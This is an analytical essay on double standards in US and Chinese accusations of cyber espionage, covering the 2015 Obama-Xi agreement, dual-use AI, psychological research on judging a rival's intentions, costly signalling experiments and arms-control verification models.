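Stuxnet is harder for Washington to defend than anything in the Snowden documents. If most experts are right about who made it, the United States and Israel physically damaged another country's equipment in peacetime, whereas no government has shown that Volt Typhoon damaged anything. An American defender could answer that Natanz enriched uranium that Iran might have used for a bomb, while a town's water supply threatens nobody. This is a good reason to judge the two acts differently, but a defender who gives it concedes that sabotage is not wrong in itself.

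### China's claim to oppose all hacking

Chinese leaders make a much broader claim than Obama, who denied only one kind of hacking. At the 2015 press conference, Xi said that China opposes and combats "the theft of commercial secrets and other kinds of hacking attacks", and Lin Jian still said much the same in 2026. Xi's statement covers every kind of hacking, so a single state-run intrusion is enough to contradict it.

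There is good evidence of many Chinese hacking operations, including the advisory on QTFY, which Lumen's research partly supports, and FireEye's records of break-ins. Chinese military texts also conflict with the claim that China opposes all hacking. FireEye quotes a 2013 Chinese military textbook on "elite, specialized network warfare forces". The Cipher Brief's *The US-China Cyber Relationship* traces back to the mid-1990s Chinese military writing on how network attacks could hinder an American defence of Taiwan. A country with such forces can sincerely oppose cybercrime, but not every kind of hacking.

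Both governments exempt themselves, but in different ways. American officials define the offence narrowly enough to leave out their own operations, while Chinese officials condemn all hacking and deny taking part. Critics can at least test the American definition. China's complaint about American conduct can still be fair. In May 2014, when Washington charged five Chinese military officers, the *Global Times* wrote that Snowden had exposed American "hypocrisy and arrogance". The editorial had a point about the NSA, but it did not answer the charge that the officers had stolen from Westinghouse.

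### What the 2015 agreement allowed

Sixteen months later the Chinese government accepted the distinction it had called hypocritical. American officials had signaled that they were preparing sanctions on Chinese companies, and Obama had called the theft of trade secrets "an act of aggression that has to stop", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit*. Beijing sent Meng Jianzhu, one of the Communist Party's most senior officials, to negotiate before the sanctions could spoil Xi's visit.

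The two presidents agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the theft of intellectual property by hacking "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". Without that clause about intent, the agreement would have banned stealing a company's secrets for any purpose. Herb Lin (2018), in *What the National Counterintelligence and Security Center Really Said*, writes that the United States did not want to rule out its own theft of intellectual property for other purposes, "and neither does China".

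The agreement thus did not restrict either country's political and military espionage. The United States gave up less than China, because Obama promised only not to do something that he said his government did not do anyway. The Diplomat's *China-US Cyber Agreements* (2015) points out that American agencies openly collect intelligence on foreign science and technology, including companies' design secrets, to "counter" rivals' advances. Private companies do most American research, so the article argues that the government inevitably passes some of this intelligence to them. The inference is plausible for defence contractors, but the article offers no example. On this reading, the agreement restricted who could receive stolen information but not the theft itself.

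A single theft can serve both national security and commerce. The Diplomat's *Evaluating the US-China Cybersecurity Agreement, Part 1* (2017) gives the example of a stolen weapon design, which strengthens an army and earns money for whoever manufactures the weapon. The distinction is also easier to draw in a country whose companies are mostly private. The Cipher Brief's *The U.S.-China Cyber Agreement* says the idea that private companies are off limits is "alien" to leaders whose state controls the most important industries. Burke (2021), in *The Obama-Xi Summit and the Prospects for a Global Norm*, notes that Obama and Xi never said where national security ended and commerce began. The Trump administration later blurred the line on the American side by treating economic security as a form of national security.

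American officials sometimes applied the distinction even when it favoured China. In 2015 Chinese hackers took the personnel records of millions of US government employees. James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, said that one had to "salute the Chinese" for it and that the United States would have done the same given the chance. His response suggests that the distinction was not invented only to criticise China.

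Farrell and Finnemore had predicted that the distinction would persuade few people abroad, yet the G20 countries, including Brazil, adopted it within two months in almost the same words. Before then, according to CFR's *U.S.-China Cyber Deal Takes Norm Against Economic Espionage Global*, Washington had made no headway with allies or adversaries. But Xi's signature was not much of a costly signal (an act that a state with aggressive aims would find hard to imitate), because he admitted no past theft and accepted no inspection.

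### Did the hacking fall?

Detected intrusions by groups with suspected links to China fell steeply. FireEye studied 262 break-ins since early 2013, 182 of them at American organisations, by 72 groups it suspected of working from China or for it. Lawfare reads FireEye's chart as showing a fall from 60 or 70 active break-ins a month in 2014 to fewer than ten from the autumn of 2015. MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks* reports that intelligence officials quietly said the same. FireEye sold protection against these hackers, so it had little to gain from announcing that they had become less active.

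However, the chart does not measure compliance, because it counts break-ins at both public and private organisations, most of which the agreement would have allowed if the motive was national security. It also counts only break-ins that FireEye could see. CFR's *U.S.-China Cyber Espionage Deal One Year Later* suggests that the hackers may have become stealthier or moved on to other countries. Kaspersky reported that Chinese hacking of Russia's defence, nuclear and aviation industries nearly tripled in the first seven months of 2016.

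The decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement, so the agreement cannot have started it. Adam Segal, quoted in The Strategist's *Hacking for ca$h* (2018), suggests two causes within China. Many military hackers had been using the army's equipment to steal for private customers after work, and Xi's anti-corruption campaign caught them. The PLA was also reorganising its hackers and telling them to concentrate on military goals.

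The dates fit the first cause better than the second, because the new force that took over the PLA's hackers was not established until December 2015. They also fit American pressure, since the Justice Department charged the five officers in May 2014, just before the decline began. FireEye credits Chinese reforms, public exposure and American pressure together, and its data cannot show how much each contributed. The agreement probably did little more than prolong a decline already under way.

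By 2018 experts disagreed about whether China was keeping its promise. In July, James Lewis of CSIS said that "most people think it's holding", according to Inside Cybersecurity's *CSIS' Lewis*. In November, Rob Joyce of the NSA said that China had gone well beyond the agreement's limits, but that attacks had fallen "dramatically" since 2015, according to Reuters' *U.S. accuses China of violating cyber espionage agreement*. The Strategist found China clearly or probably in breach of its promises to the United States, Germany and Australia. Its evidence for Germany and Australia was poor: a survey of German companies that did not isolate Chinese hacking, an attack on an Australian university, and a theft that became public before Australia had any agreement with China.

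Segal and Laskai give two explanations for why the thefts resumed. China may never have meant to stop, and may have used the agreement as cover while it moved the work from easily detected army units to more skilful hackers at the Ministry of State Security. Or it may have decided, once the Trump administration imposed tariffs and blocked Chinese investment, that it had nothing left to gain from restraint. Only the first explanation implies bad faith, and an American who is sure of it without inside evidence is attributing motive as the research on judging rivals would predict.

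Claims about the trend since then are also hard to use. The Strategist has reported that cyber operations against private companies have quadrupled since 2015, but that figure is not limited to China. The Australian institute that publishes The Strategist also took US State Department money for its report on the subject, *State-sponsored economic cyber-espionage for commercial purposes* (Priyandita and Hogeveen, 2025).

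### Three acts compared

Whether unequal blame is justified depends on the act:

| Act | Documented for China | Documented for the United States | Still secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political espionage | Yes, against many governments | Yes, in the Snowden documents | How much each side does |
| Pre-positioning in infrastructure | Access to American civilian networks; the purpose is an inference | Legal authority, an order to identify targets, Stuxnet; access inside China is only alleged | Orders, target lists and current access |
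| Commercial theft | Yes, though proof of who received the secrets is rare | Spying on foreign companies; no proven transfer to a competitor | What agencies pass to contractors; how far Beijing directs the thefts |

There is little reason to blame either side more for political espionage. Both do it, both know the other does it, and both presidents tacitly accepted it in 2015. Hacking dissidents is an exception, because a government that hacks an exiled critic is usually trying to silence them rather than gather information, as it would be with a foreign ministry.

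Confident Americans are most likely to be wrong about pre-positioning. The public evidence against China is much stronger, but the gaps in threat reporting would produce that imbalance even if the United States did the same. Public evidence about the United States suggests similar conduct. Besides the legal authority for clandestine preparation and the Pentagon's reported interest in mapping China's grid, the *New York Times* reported in 2019 that the United States had placed malicious code in Russia's power grid, which President Trump denied. None of this proves that American hackers are inside Chinese power stations, and China's accusation about its Time Service Center lacks independent confirmation. But the evidence can't support an official's claim that only China does such things.

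Harsher blame for China is best justified in the case of commercial theft. American prosecutors and several companies have documented Chinese theft over many years, while Snowden's leak, which embarrassed the NSA in many other ways, has produced no comparable American case, though secrecy could still hide one. Even so, the proof is less complete than the rhetoric. Of the 31 charges in the indictment of the five officers, only one concerned passing trade secrets to Chinese civilian companies, and most of the rest were for offences such as computer fraud and identity theft (The Diplomat, 2015). Prosecutors may have preferred charges that were easier to prove, but that would itself show how hard it is to trace a stolen file to its final user.

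### When civilian and military AI look alike

AI makes the final user even harder to identify. FireEye often could not tell whether hackers who took navigation software wanted it for weapons or for commerce. The same uncertainty applies to technology that a country buys or develops legally. Kot (2025) examines this problem in an Oxford thesis, *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, and uses the term "dual-use distinguishability" for how easily one state can tell another's civilian uses of a technology from its military ones. When they are hard to tell apart, a state cannot prove that it is peaceful, even if it is, and an aggressive state can hide its intentions. A frightened rival then treats civilian technology as military and tries to get ahead or hold the other country back, which gives that country a reason to do the same.

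Earlier writers attributed the difficulty of separating civilian from military uses to the technology itself. A large AI model that can plan deliveries for a supermarket can also plan them for an army. Kot argues that the difficulty also depends on a country's political economy, specifically how far the state can make private companies do what it wants and how closely civilian and military industries work together. Since the 1990s, American officials have tried to allow sales of dual-use technology to China for civilian purposes and refuse them for military ones. Kot says they found this harder as Xi tied companies, the state and the army more closely together. In October 2022 they restricted exports of advanced chips to all of China. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, said that the United States was "not seeking a decoupling from China", while one analyst thought the controls were designed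 to block China's economic rise.

Kot's theory makes the American decision understandable without making China the aggressor, and it also applies to the United States. Kot cites research that finds American public and private institutions more deeply intertwined in defence innovation than Chinese ones, although American officials describe China's policy of "military-civil fusion" as abnormal and threatening. American AI companies that once refused defence work increasingly welcome it. On defence ties alone, Beijing has at least as much reason to suspect an American chatbot company as Washington has to suspect a Chinese one. But the Chinese government has more power over private companies, and by that measure China looks worse.

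Kot studied one pair of countries and warns against generalising from it. Hostility alone could also explain one of the thesis's examples, which is that Taiwan's dominance in advanced chips worries Washington less than China's progress does. Kot takes this as evidence that technology alone does not determine fear, but Taiwan is a partner and China is a rival, so the difference could have nothing to do with how well Washington can tell civilian from military uses.

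Matched comparisons are of limited use for general-purpose AI models, because such a model has no target until someone uses it. An official who calls a Chinese company's new model a military threat may be right to be cautious, but calling it "aggressive" would rest entirely on a guess about motive.

### Evidence of bias and of sound judgement

Herb Lin shows how a justified complaint can turn into a biased one. In 2018 the American counterintelligence centre reported that Chinese economic espionage continued, though at lower volumes than before the 2015 agreement between the two countries. The centre defined economic espionage as taking trade secrets without the owner's permission, and left out the agreement's clause about commercial advantage. *Defense News* presented the report as a warning that Chinese theft was growing despite the agreement. Under the centre's definition, American agencies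 would also commit economic espionage if they stole a Chinese company's designs to give to the Pentagon. Lin accepts that Chinese theft is a threat and may have broken the agreement, but he calls complaints about things that the United States also does "gratuitous China-bashing".

The useful evidence is whether accusers keep to the same definition when their own side or a friendly country meets it. Clapper's remark about the personnel records passes that test, but the definition in Obama's directive does not. Accusers should also be able to show where stolen information went, for instance by matching a Chinese company's product to a stolen design. Without that, they have evidence of espionage but can only suspect commercial theft.

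Each side's list of targets would be the most informative evidence about pre-positioning. If the American list left out civilian power and water systems, American officials would have good grounds for treating Volt Typhoon as worse than their own operations. An American list probably exists, because Obama directed officials in 2012 to identify targets, but neither government has published one.

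## How double standards change judgements of a rival's intentions

Without such lists, officials have to infer a rival's intentions from what it does. Psychologists and political scientists have run experiments on how people do this. Most of the participants were students or ordinary citizens, and few of the experiments concerned hacking or AI.

### Judging an act by who did it

In *Attitudes Toward U.S. and Russian Actions* (1965), the psychologist Stuart Oskamp gave American college students a list of hostile and conciliatory acts that both the United States and the Soviet Union had carried out. The students rated the same acts more favourably when they believed the United States was responsible.

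A student could have defended those ratings by pointing out that Soviet troops had crushed the Hungarian uprising nine years earlier, so a new Soviet missile base might reasonably have seemed more worrying than an American one. Studies that include people from both sides of a conflict avoid this problem, because two contradictory accounts of the same act can't both be right.

*Motive attribution asymmetry for love vs. hate drives intractable conflict* (Waytz, Young and Ginges, 2014) reports five studies of 661 American Democrats and Republicans, 995 Israelis and 1,266 Palestinians. Participants attributed their own group's aggression more to love of their group than to hatred of the other, but attributed the other group's aggression more to hatred. Among Israelis, this bias also strengthened the belief that the conflict could not be settled.

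In one of these studies the researchers offered Democrats and Republicans money for judging the other party accurately, and the bias shrank. So people can judge a rival more accurately when they have an incentive to. Officials have more at stake than survey respondents, but those who overestimate a rival's hostility may never find out, because they will avoid the dealings that would have proved them wrong.

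*Perspective Taking and Security Dilemma Thinking* (2024) is the experiment closest to the present case. Kertzer, Brutger and Quek surveyed the public in China and the United States about two imaginary confrontations, one in the South China Sea and one in Hawaii. In both countries, people attributed their own side's actions to defensive motives and the other side's to offensive ones, though according to Abbe the Chinese respondents were much more suspicious than the Americans.

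The researchers collected their data in 2016. In later polls that Abbe cites, the share of Americans who called China an enemy peaked at 42% in 2024. Opinion has softened a little since, but 71% still viewed China unfavourably in 2026.

The Carnegie Endowment (2015) analysed surveys of elites and the public in China and the United States and found that people who believed strongly in their own country's special virtues did not necessarily denigrate the other country. A white paper that only praises the Chinese military may therefore do less harm than one that also accuses the United States of seeking supremacy.

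These studies measured attitudes that people already had. None of the researchers asked people to read a defence strategy or threat report and then say what they thought of the rival. The results make it likely that readers bring a double standard to such texts, but they don't show how much the texts add to it.

### When imagining the rival's view backfires

Asking people to look at a dispute from the rival's side is an obvious remedy, but it had opposite effects on Americans and Chinese in a study by Kertzer, Brutger and Quek. Americans who first considered the rival's view became more willing to respond to de-escalation by de-escalating themselves. Chinese respondents who did so became more inclined to escalate, because they took American restraint for weakness.

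Abbe uses this result to argue that taking an adversary's perspective can worsen security-dilemma thinking when people already feel threatened. Perspective-taking tends to strengthen whatever relationship already exists. In one study she describes, students in Zhejiang played a game in which they could send money to a partner. Thinking about the partner's point of view led them to send more when the game was cooperative and less when it was competitive. She also cites Pierce and colleagues, who found that competitors who took each other's perspective became more willing to lie, apparently to protect themselves from an opponent they now expected to be selfish.

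This makes sense if people start by assuming the rival is hostile. Someone who believes China is planning aggression, and then tries hard to think like a Chinese general, will imagine an aggressive general.

In *Effort versus accuracy*, Landau-Wells (2024) tested how well people can imagine what others find threatening. She asked half of her 839 American respondents how dangerous they found either climate change or illegal immigration, and what harms they feared from it. The other half guessed how people worried about the issue would answer. Guessers who shared the worry did better than chance. Those who did not share it landed within the range of real answers less often than random guesses would have, although their misses were closer than random ones. They seem to have made an effort but misjudged what worried people think.

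Landau-Wells studied Americans guessing about people worried over two political issues. Sharing the sense of danger explained the accuracy of their guesses better than sharing a party or ideology did. If this carries over to foreign policy, an American who does not see the Pentagon's AI programme as a threat will have trouble working out why a Chinese official does, even with a sincere effort. But applying the finding to rival governments is a large extrapolation.

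Perspective taking doesn't always backfire. In research summarised in the Journal of Politics blog post *Perspective Taking Through Partisan Eyes*, Casler and Groves asked nearly 5,000 Americans about an imaginary treaty on climate change or nuclear proliferation. Some first had to consider the view of the Chinese or Indian leader. This made little difference to overall support for the treaty, but it raised support considerably among independents and moderate Republicans. *Patriotism or Pressure?* (2025), a reanalysis of survey experiments in China and the United States, found that perspective taking reduced the desire to escalate and that nationalism predicted hawkish views more consistently.

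Abbe also describes a simulated arms race between Canadian participants in which outcomes were more peaceful when both players took the other's perspective. Together, these findings suggest that perspective taking is risky where distrust is high, especially if only one side does it. Abbe prefers what she calls perspective *seeking*, looking for evidence of what the rival thinks instead of imagining it.

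Telling people about the security dilemma doesn't seem to help much either. Bell and Quek (2025) surveyed people in both countries in early 2020 and again in mid-2023. They reminded respondents of four things that theorists expect to calm fears: defensive and offensive weapons can look different, the two economies depend on each other, both countries have nuclear weapons, and the other side faces the same dilemma. None of these reminders easily reduced the sense of threat. Correctly pointing out a double standard in a government's statements may also persuade very few people.

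### How much does culture explain?

Abbe's monograph is mainly about culture, but some of her evidence for a contrast between American and East Asian observers comes from the press. She cites Morris and Peng, who found that Chinese newspapers explained murders more by circumstances and American newspapers more by the murderer's personality. Kertzer, Brutger and Quek found that Chinese respondents were more suspicious of a rival than Americans were. If people applied the newspapers' habits to countries, the Chinese respondents should have been quicker than Americans to see a rival's actions as a response to its situation.

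Abbe reports both findings and suggests that a strong sense of threat biases Chinese perspective taking. A study by Chiu and colleagues, which she also cites, offers another possible explanation. People who wanted a quick, definite answer fell back on their culture's usual explanation for behaviour, which was the individual's character for Americans and the group's character for Chinese participants. A country is a group, so a Chinese observer might make allowances for a murderer but not for the United States. This is a guess, because Chiu and colleagues did not ask about countries.

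Some of Abbe's other sources cast doubt on the general contrast. One team gave Americans and Chinese 12 tests of thinking and perception under standard conditions and found very few differences. In another experiment, participants had to move objects on a grid while remembering that their partner could not see all of them. Americans failed to take the partner's view fully into account in 24% of trials, while Chinese students almost never did. But in a similar test by other researchers, British and Taiwanese participants showed much the same biases.

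Many of the findings about "East Asians" also come from Japan, Korea or Singapore. Abbe acknowledges that the results are mixed and warns that they describe average tendencies, but the findings are still a poor basis for predicting how officials in Beijing will interpret an American statement.

Cultural training could make matters worse. Mor and colleagues found that American and British students overestimated how collectivist Chinese students were, when the two groups' values were in fact quite similar. American adults made better estimates after Mor's team prompted them to think about what they had in common with a Chinese student. Abbe recommends teaching American officers and officials about both cultural differences and similarities, and this result suggests that the similarities deserve at least as much time.

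### Spirals, deterrence and bad faith

*Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (Jervis, 1976) describes two models of what happens after an official has decided what a rival wants, and the two lead to opposite advice.

In the deterrence model, the danger is an aggressor who doubts that others have the strength or will to stop him. Concessions convince him that they are weak, so he demands more. In the spiral model, which describes the security dilemma, the danger is fear, so threats make things worse and restraint might help. Glaser (2024) applies this distinction to current policy in *Fear Factor*, where deterrence is the standard prescription for a greedy state, but an insecure state is a harder problem because measures meant to deter it may frighten it.

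Choosing between the models requires judging the rival's motives, and asymmetric blame distorts that judgement. An official who attributes every Chinese act to aggressive aims will always choose deterrence, and a Chinese official who thinks the same of Americans will respond with deterrence too.

People may also lean towards deterrence before they have looked at the evidence. *Shooting from the Hip*, by Rathbun, Pomeroy and Kertzer, reports four studies, including an experiment with time pressure and an analysis of what American officials wrote and said during the Cold War. The studies found that standing firm is the intuitive response and that careful thought tends towards diplomacy. A crisis that leaves little time to think would therefore push officials towards standing firm, which is the wrong response if the rival is frightened. Pomeroy adds in *The Damocles Delusion* that feeling their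 own country is powerful makes people see more threats. If so, the military dominance that the Pentagon wants from AI might not make American officials feel any safer.

Jervis gave an example of how firmly people can hold beliefs about a rival's motives despite evidence. During a 1967 truce in Vietnam, American officials took the presence of North Vietnamese forces in the South as a sign of continued aggressive intentions. The United States was also sending in more troops and supplies, but the officials did not recognise that Hanoi could interpret this the same way.

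Rivals can also overlook each other's restraint. After US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in August 2022, China launched missiles that landed near the island and in Japan's exclusive economic zone. According to Abbe, American leaders later noted that each side tended to read too much into the other's actions and give too little weight to its restraint.

Ole Holsti described a more extreme case, the "inherent bad faith" model, in which an observer explains even friendly acts as signs of hostility or weakness. In *The Belief System and National Images* (1962), he analysed thousands of statements about the Soviet Union by John Foster Dulles, US secretary of state from 1953 to 1959. When Dulles thought the Soviet government was behaving less aggressively, he attributed this to its weaknesses and failures, and his overall opinion of it hardly changed. When Moscow announced in 1956 that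 it would cut its armed forces by 1.2 million men, he said he would rather have the men standing guard than making atomic bombs.

Dulles's concern was reasonable, since the Soviet Union could have moved the men into weapons factories. A rival may cooperate only because it is weak or wants to deceive. But someone who holds the bad-faith model would explain cooperation the same way even if the rival had genuinely changed.

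### Two observers and the same evidence

An invented example shows how much such assumptions matter. Two analysts, Ruth and Paul, are studying a rival that may be either a security-seeker, which wants only to be safe, or an aggressor. Each initially gives both possibilities a probability of 0.5. They then learn that the rival has broken into a foreign network and, later, that it has cooperated in some way, such as by sharing a warning about a dangerous software flaw.

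Ruth puts the probability of the intrusion at 0.5 for a security-seeker, since it might want warning of an attack, and 0.8 for an aggressor. She puts the probability of the cooperative act at 0.8 for a security-seeker and 0.4 for an aggressor. Paul agrees with her about how often aggressors intrude and how often security-seekers cooperate. But he thinks security-seekers rarely intrude (0.1) and aggressors fake cooperation as often as security-seekers offer it (0.8).

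Ruth and Paul update their beliefs by multiplying the starting probability of each type by the probability that a rival of that type would do both acts. This assumes the two acts are independent once the rival's type is fixed. Ruth's scores are 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.20 for a security-seeker and 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.16 for an aggressor, so her belief that the rival is a security-seeker is 0.20 ÷ (0.20 + 0.16), or about 0.56. Paul's scores are 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.04 and 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.32, so his belief is 0.04 ÷ (0.04 + 0.32), or about 0.11.

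| Belief that the rival seeks only security | Ruth | Paul |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| After the intrusion | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| After the cooperative act | 0.56 | 0.11 |

Suppose each now has to decide whether to cooperate. Mutual cooperation is worth 4, exploiting a cooperative rival 3, mutual defection 1, and being exploited 0. If *p* is the chance that the rival is a security-seeker, and security-seekers cooperate while aggressors defect, cooperating is worth 4*p* and defecting is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*). Cooperating is better when *p* is above 0.5. Ruth's estimate of *p* is just above 0.5, and Paul's is far below it.

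Paul reasoned correctly from his assumptions, so the disagreement comes entirely from the assumptions themselves. Self-exemption skews his figure of 0.1 for the chance that a security-seeker would intrude. He presumably regards his own country as a security-seeker. If it also breaks into foreign networks, as the NSA did in the BYZANTINE CANDOR case, then he knows of at least one security-seeker that intrudes, and 0.1 looks too low. But he will not notice this counterexample if he calls his own side's operations "preparation of the environment" and uses "intrusion" only for the rival's.

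Paul's other assumption is a numerical version of Holsti's bad-faith model. He expects both types of rival to cooperate equally often, so he learns nothing when the rival cooperates. Either assumption alone would have stopped him from cooperating, since his belief would have ended at 0.20 with only the first and 0.38 with only the second.

Evidence can correct one of these mistakes more easily than the other. If Paul were wrong only about intrusions, each cooperative act would double his odds that the rival is seeking security. Three such acts would raise his probability to 0.5, and a fourth would raise it further. If he also believes that aggressors fake cooperation as often as security-seeking states cooperate, even a hundred cooperative acts would not change his estimate.

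But Paul may be right. A figure of 0.1 could be realistic for some targets, such as a town's water supply, which offers few secrets worth stealing. Some aggressors are also good at faking. If his assumptions are correct, the true chance that the rival is a security-seeker is 0.11, and if Ruth cooperates, an aggressor will exploit her about eight times in nine. She will earn 0.44 on average by cooperating, compared with 1.22 by defecting.

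If Ruth's assumptions are correct, Paul loses little by refusing to cooperate, as long as the rival keeps cooperating. He earns 2.11 on average by defecting and 2.22 by cooperating. Once a security-seeking rival expects Paul to defect, it will defect too, and he will earn 1. Distrust can therefore seem nearly harmless in a single encounter, because most of the loss comes later, after the rival has learned to expect it.

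### What makes a friendly act believable

Paul would be right to ignore a cooperative act that required no sacrifice from the rival. In *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), Andrew Kydd worked out when a cooperative act should change an observer's mind. He defined trust as the probability that the other side prefers mutual cooperation to exploiting its partner.

Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, explain and test an existing model in which two players meet twice and choose each time whether to cooperate. Each player is either benign or hostile, and knows its own type but not the other's. Both types lose equally if the other player exploits them, but only a hostile player prefers exploiting a cooperative partner to cooperating with it. A hostile player who shows restraint therefore gives up an opportunity that a benign player doesn't want,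 which makes restraint a costly signal.

Players can learn each other's intentions from a first meeting if the stakes are in a range where benign players cooperate and hostile ones don't. If the stakes are very low, a hostile player will cooperate in order to cheat when more is at stake, so cooperation reveals little about intentions. If they are very high, even a benign player won't dare to cooperate. Kydd showed that a suitable range always exists between these extremes. Less trusting players only need to start with lower stakes.

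This result is hopeful because it implies that two frightened but peaceful governments could always find a way to cooperate, however little they trusted each other at first. The main opponents of this view are offensive realists, who argue that states can't know one another's intentions and must assume the worst.

Yoder and Haynes ran the game at Purdue University with 321 people, nearly all of them undergraduates, and collected 8,046 observations. They assigned types at random and told players the chance that their partner was benign, which was one third, one half or two thirds. The stakes in the first meeting ranged from one fifth to twice those in the second. A benign player in the second meeting earned $1 for mutual cooperation, 67 cents for exploiting the partner, 33 cents for mutual defection and nothing for being exploited.

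The signals worked as Kydd expected. Benign players sent fewer than 60% of the cooperative signals at the lowest stakes, but nearly 85% at the highest. Players trusted a partner more after a costlier signal. Pairs of benign players cooperated most often in the second meeting when the first had been moderately important.

But the players cooperated far less than Kydd's model predicts. In 14 of the 18 combinations of trust and stakes, every pair of benign players should have cooperated in the second meeting. Even in the best conditions, with high trust and equal stakes, only 54% did. When trust was low, 60% to 80% of benign pairs failed to cooperate at the middling stakes where signalling should have worked best. Initial distrust therefore did more harm than the model predicts. If harsh labels lower trust before talks begin, good signals may not compensate for the damage.

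Some of the players behaved like Paul. In conditions where a benign player should have cooperated at the first meeting, 43.4% of choices were defections. Yoder and Haynes found that, after seeing their partner cooperate, benign players who had defected first raised their trust by 0.189 on average, compared with 0.254 for players who had cooperated. The defectors guessed their partner's type correctly 65% of the time, and the cooperators 79%.

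The defectors' caution cost them money. When trust was high and the first-round stakes were 0.6 times those in the second, players who cooperated in the first round earned an average of 91 cents, while those who defected earned 65. Fear of loss may explain part of this behaviour, but not why the defectors guessed less accurately.

The participants in this experiment did not play as Chinese or Americans, and none had read a threat report, yet some assumed the worst even when the experimenter told them the odds. Double standards are therefore unlikely to be the only reason governments distrust each other, and removing them would leave some distrust.

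A signal can also fail because the sender and the receiver understand it differently. In three experiments in 2016, summarised in the University of Hong Kong's *Professor Kai QUEK*, Quek studied players who could pay a cost to show that they would stand firm. Determined players were more likely to pay, but their opponents did not back down as the senders expected. In *The Price of Peace* (2019), Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun likewise criticise the common assumption that the meaning of a costly signal is obvious. An American official who considers a concession a major sacrifice can't rely on anyone in Beijing to see it that way.

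### From students to officials

Yoder and Haynes tested students in a laboratory, but they argue that the direction of their results should still hold for the officials who run foreign policy, because people with more experience of such dealings would probably follow the logic of signalling more closely. By the same reasoning, the shortfall in cooperation might be smaller among officials. They also cite research in which American military officers gathered information and made decisions differently from students.

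Other evidence suggests that the gap between political elites and the public is modest. In *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022), Kertzer compared 162 pairs of experimental treatments given to both groups and concluded that political scientists overstate how differently they make decisions. In another study, members of Israel's parliament responded to costly signals of resolve, but how much they responded depended more on whether they were hawks or doves than on their military or political experience. Seniority alone is therefore unlikely to correct Paul's double standard.

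Officials also decide in groups, and in *Diplomacy by Committee* (2025), Wayne, Mukaigawara, Kertzer and Holmes found little reason to expect groups to correct individual mistakes. Groups in their experiment began with higher estimates of an adversary's resolve than individuals did, and changed their minds less when they received new information. Resolve means determination to stand firm, and a purely defensive country can have plenty of it, so the experiment doesn't show that groups are quicker to think a rival aggressive. But a committee that holds on to its first impression will be hard to reassure.

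*Hawkish Biases and Group Decision-Making* (2022) reports three group experiments on biases that make people more hawkish. One was reactive devaluation, the tendency to think less of a proposal because a rival made it. Groups were just as biased as individuals, and more diverse groups were no less biased.

Who takes part in a decision still matters. Jost, Kertzer, Min and Schub studied 2,685 discussions between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988. The more that hawks dominated a discussion, the more likely the president was to choose a confrontational policy, even after accounting for his own views. Unlike a survey, the study provides evidence about real decisions, but it covers only one country during the Cold War. There is no comparable study of the leaders around Xi Jinping, and the Chinese respondents in these experiments were members of the public.

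The best recent evidence on American professionals is *Under Pressure* (Cerny and Truex, 2024), which draws on more than 50 interviews and a survey of nearly 500 people who work on foreign policy and national security. Participants' opinions about China varied noticeably, but many complained of "groupthink" or "hawkflation", and about a quarter noted professional pressure. If people soften or hide their doubts about the hawkish view, Washington's published writing will look more hostile and united than the people who produce it, and Chinese analysts have to rely mainly on that writing.

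## Why verification proposals are read as spying

Two governments that distrust each other can still make an agreement if each can check that the other is keeping it. But checking means letting a rival's inspectors, aircraft or sensors near places where a government keeps its secrets. Officials who expect aggression tend to think the rival will use that access to spy, and they have sometimes been right.

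### How much an inspector may see

Countries spent about $2.7 trillion on their armed forces in 2016. Rivals could save much of that by agreeing to limits, but they rarely do. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that inspections are part of the reason, because a team that checks a base for banned weapons may also find out how to attack it. They think the usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, can't be the whole story, since a government could prove its honesty by letting inspectors go anywhere at any time.

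In their model, one state could arm in secret and another monitors it. Monitoring must catch cheating often enough that cheating doesn't pay. But it must not expose so much that the monitoring state would gain more from attacking, or from building up its own forces, than from keeping the deal. Let *t* be the chance that monitoring detects cheating. Where ordinary spying can't detect enough, the two states can agree on inspections only if

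lowest *t* that deters cheating ≤ highest *t* that is safe for the inspected state.

Coe and Vaynman assume that both states know what the other stands to gain, so their model leaves out suspicion. A simplified version with invented numbers shows the effect suspicion would have. Suppose a state gains 4 by cheating undetected and loses 6 if caught. If *t* is the chance of being caught, cheating is worth 4(1 − *t*) − 6*t*, which is zero or less when *t* is at least 0.4. Suppose also that the deal is worth 3 to the inspecting state, while exploiting what its inspectors learn is worth 4*t*, since more thorough inspections reveal more. The inspecting state will keep the deal as long as *t* is at most 0.75.

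If the inspecting state thinks its rival is bent on aggression and would gain 9 from cheating, it will insist on a *t* of at least 0.6. If the inspected state thinks the inspecting state is the aggressor and would gain 6*t* from the secrets its inspectors learn, it will refuse any *t* above 0.5.

| Who expects aggression | Lowest acceptable *t* | Highest acceptable *t* | Room for a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
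| Neither | 0.40 | 0.75 | Wide |
| Inspecting state only | 0.60 | 0.75 | Narrow |
| Inspected state only | 0.40 | 0.50 | Narrow |
| Both | 0.60 | 0.50 | None |

Either suspicion alone leaves some room. Together they rule out a deal, even if both are mistaken.

Coe and Vaynman also prove that if inspections revealed nothing but cheating, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, because the two states could make monitoring as thorough as they liked. Suspicion can therefore prevent a deal only if inspections also reveal other information. In the example, a method that revealed half as much of that information would reduce 6*t* to 3*t*, and even the two suspicious states could accept any *t* of 0.6 or more.

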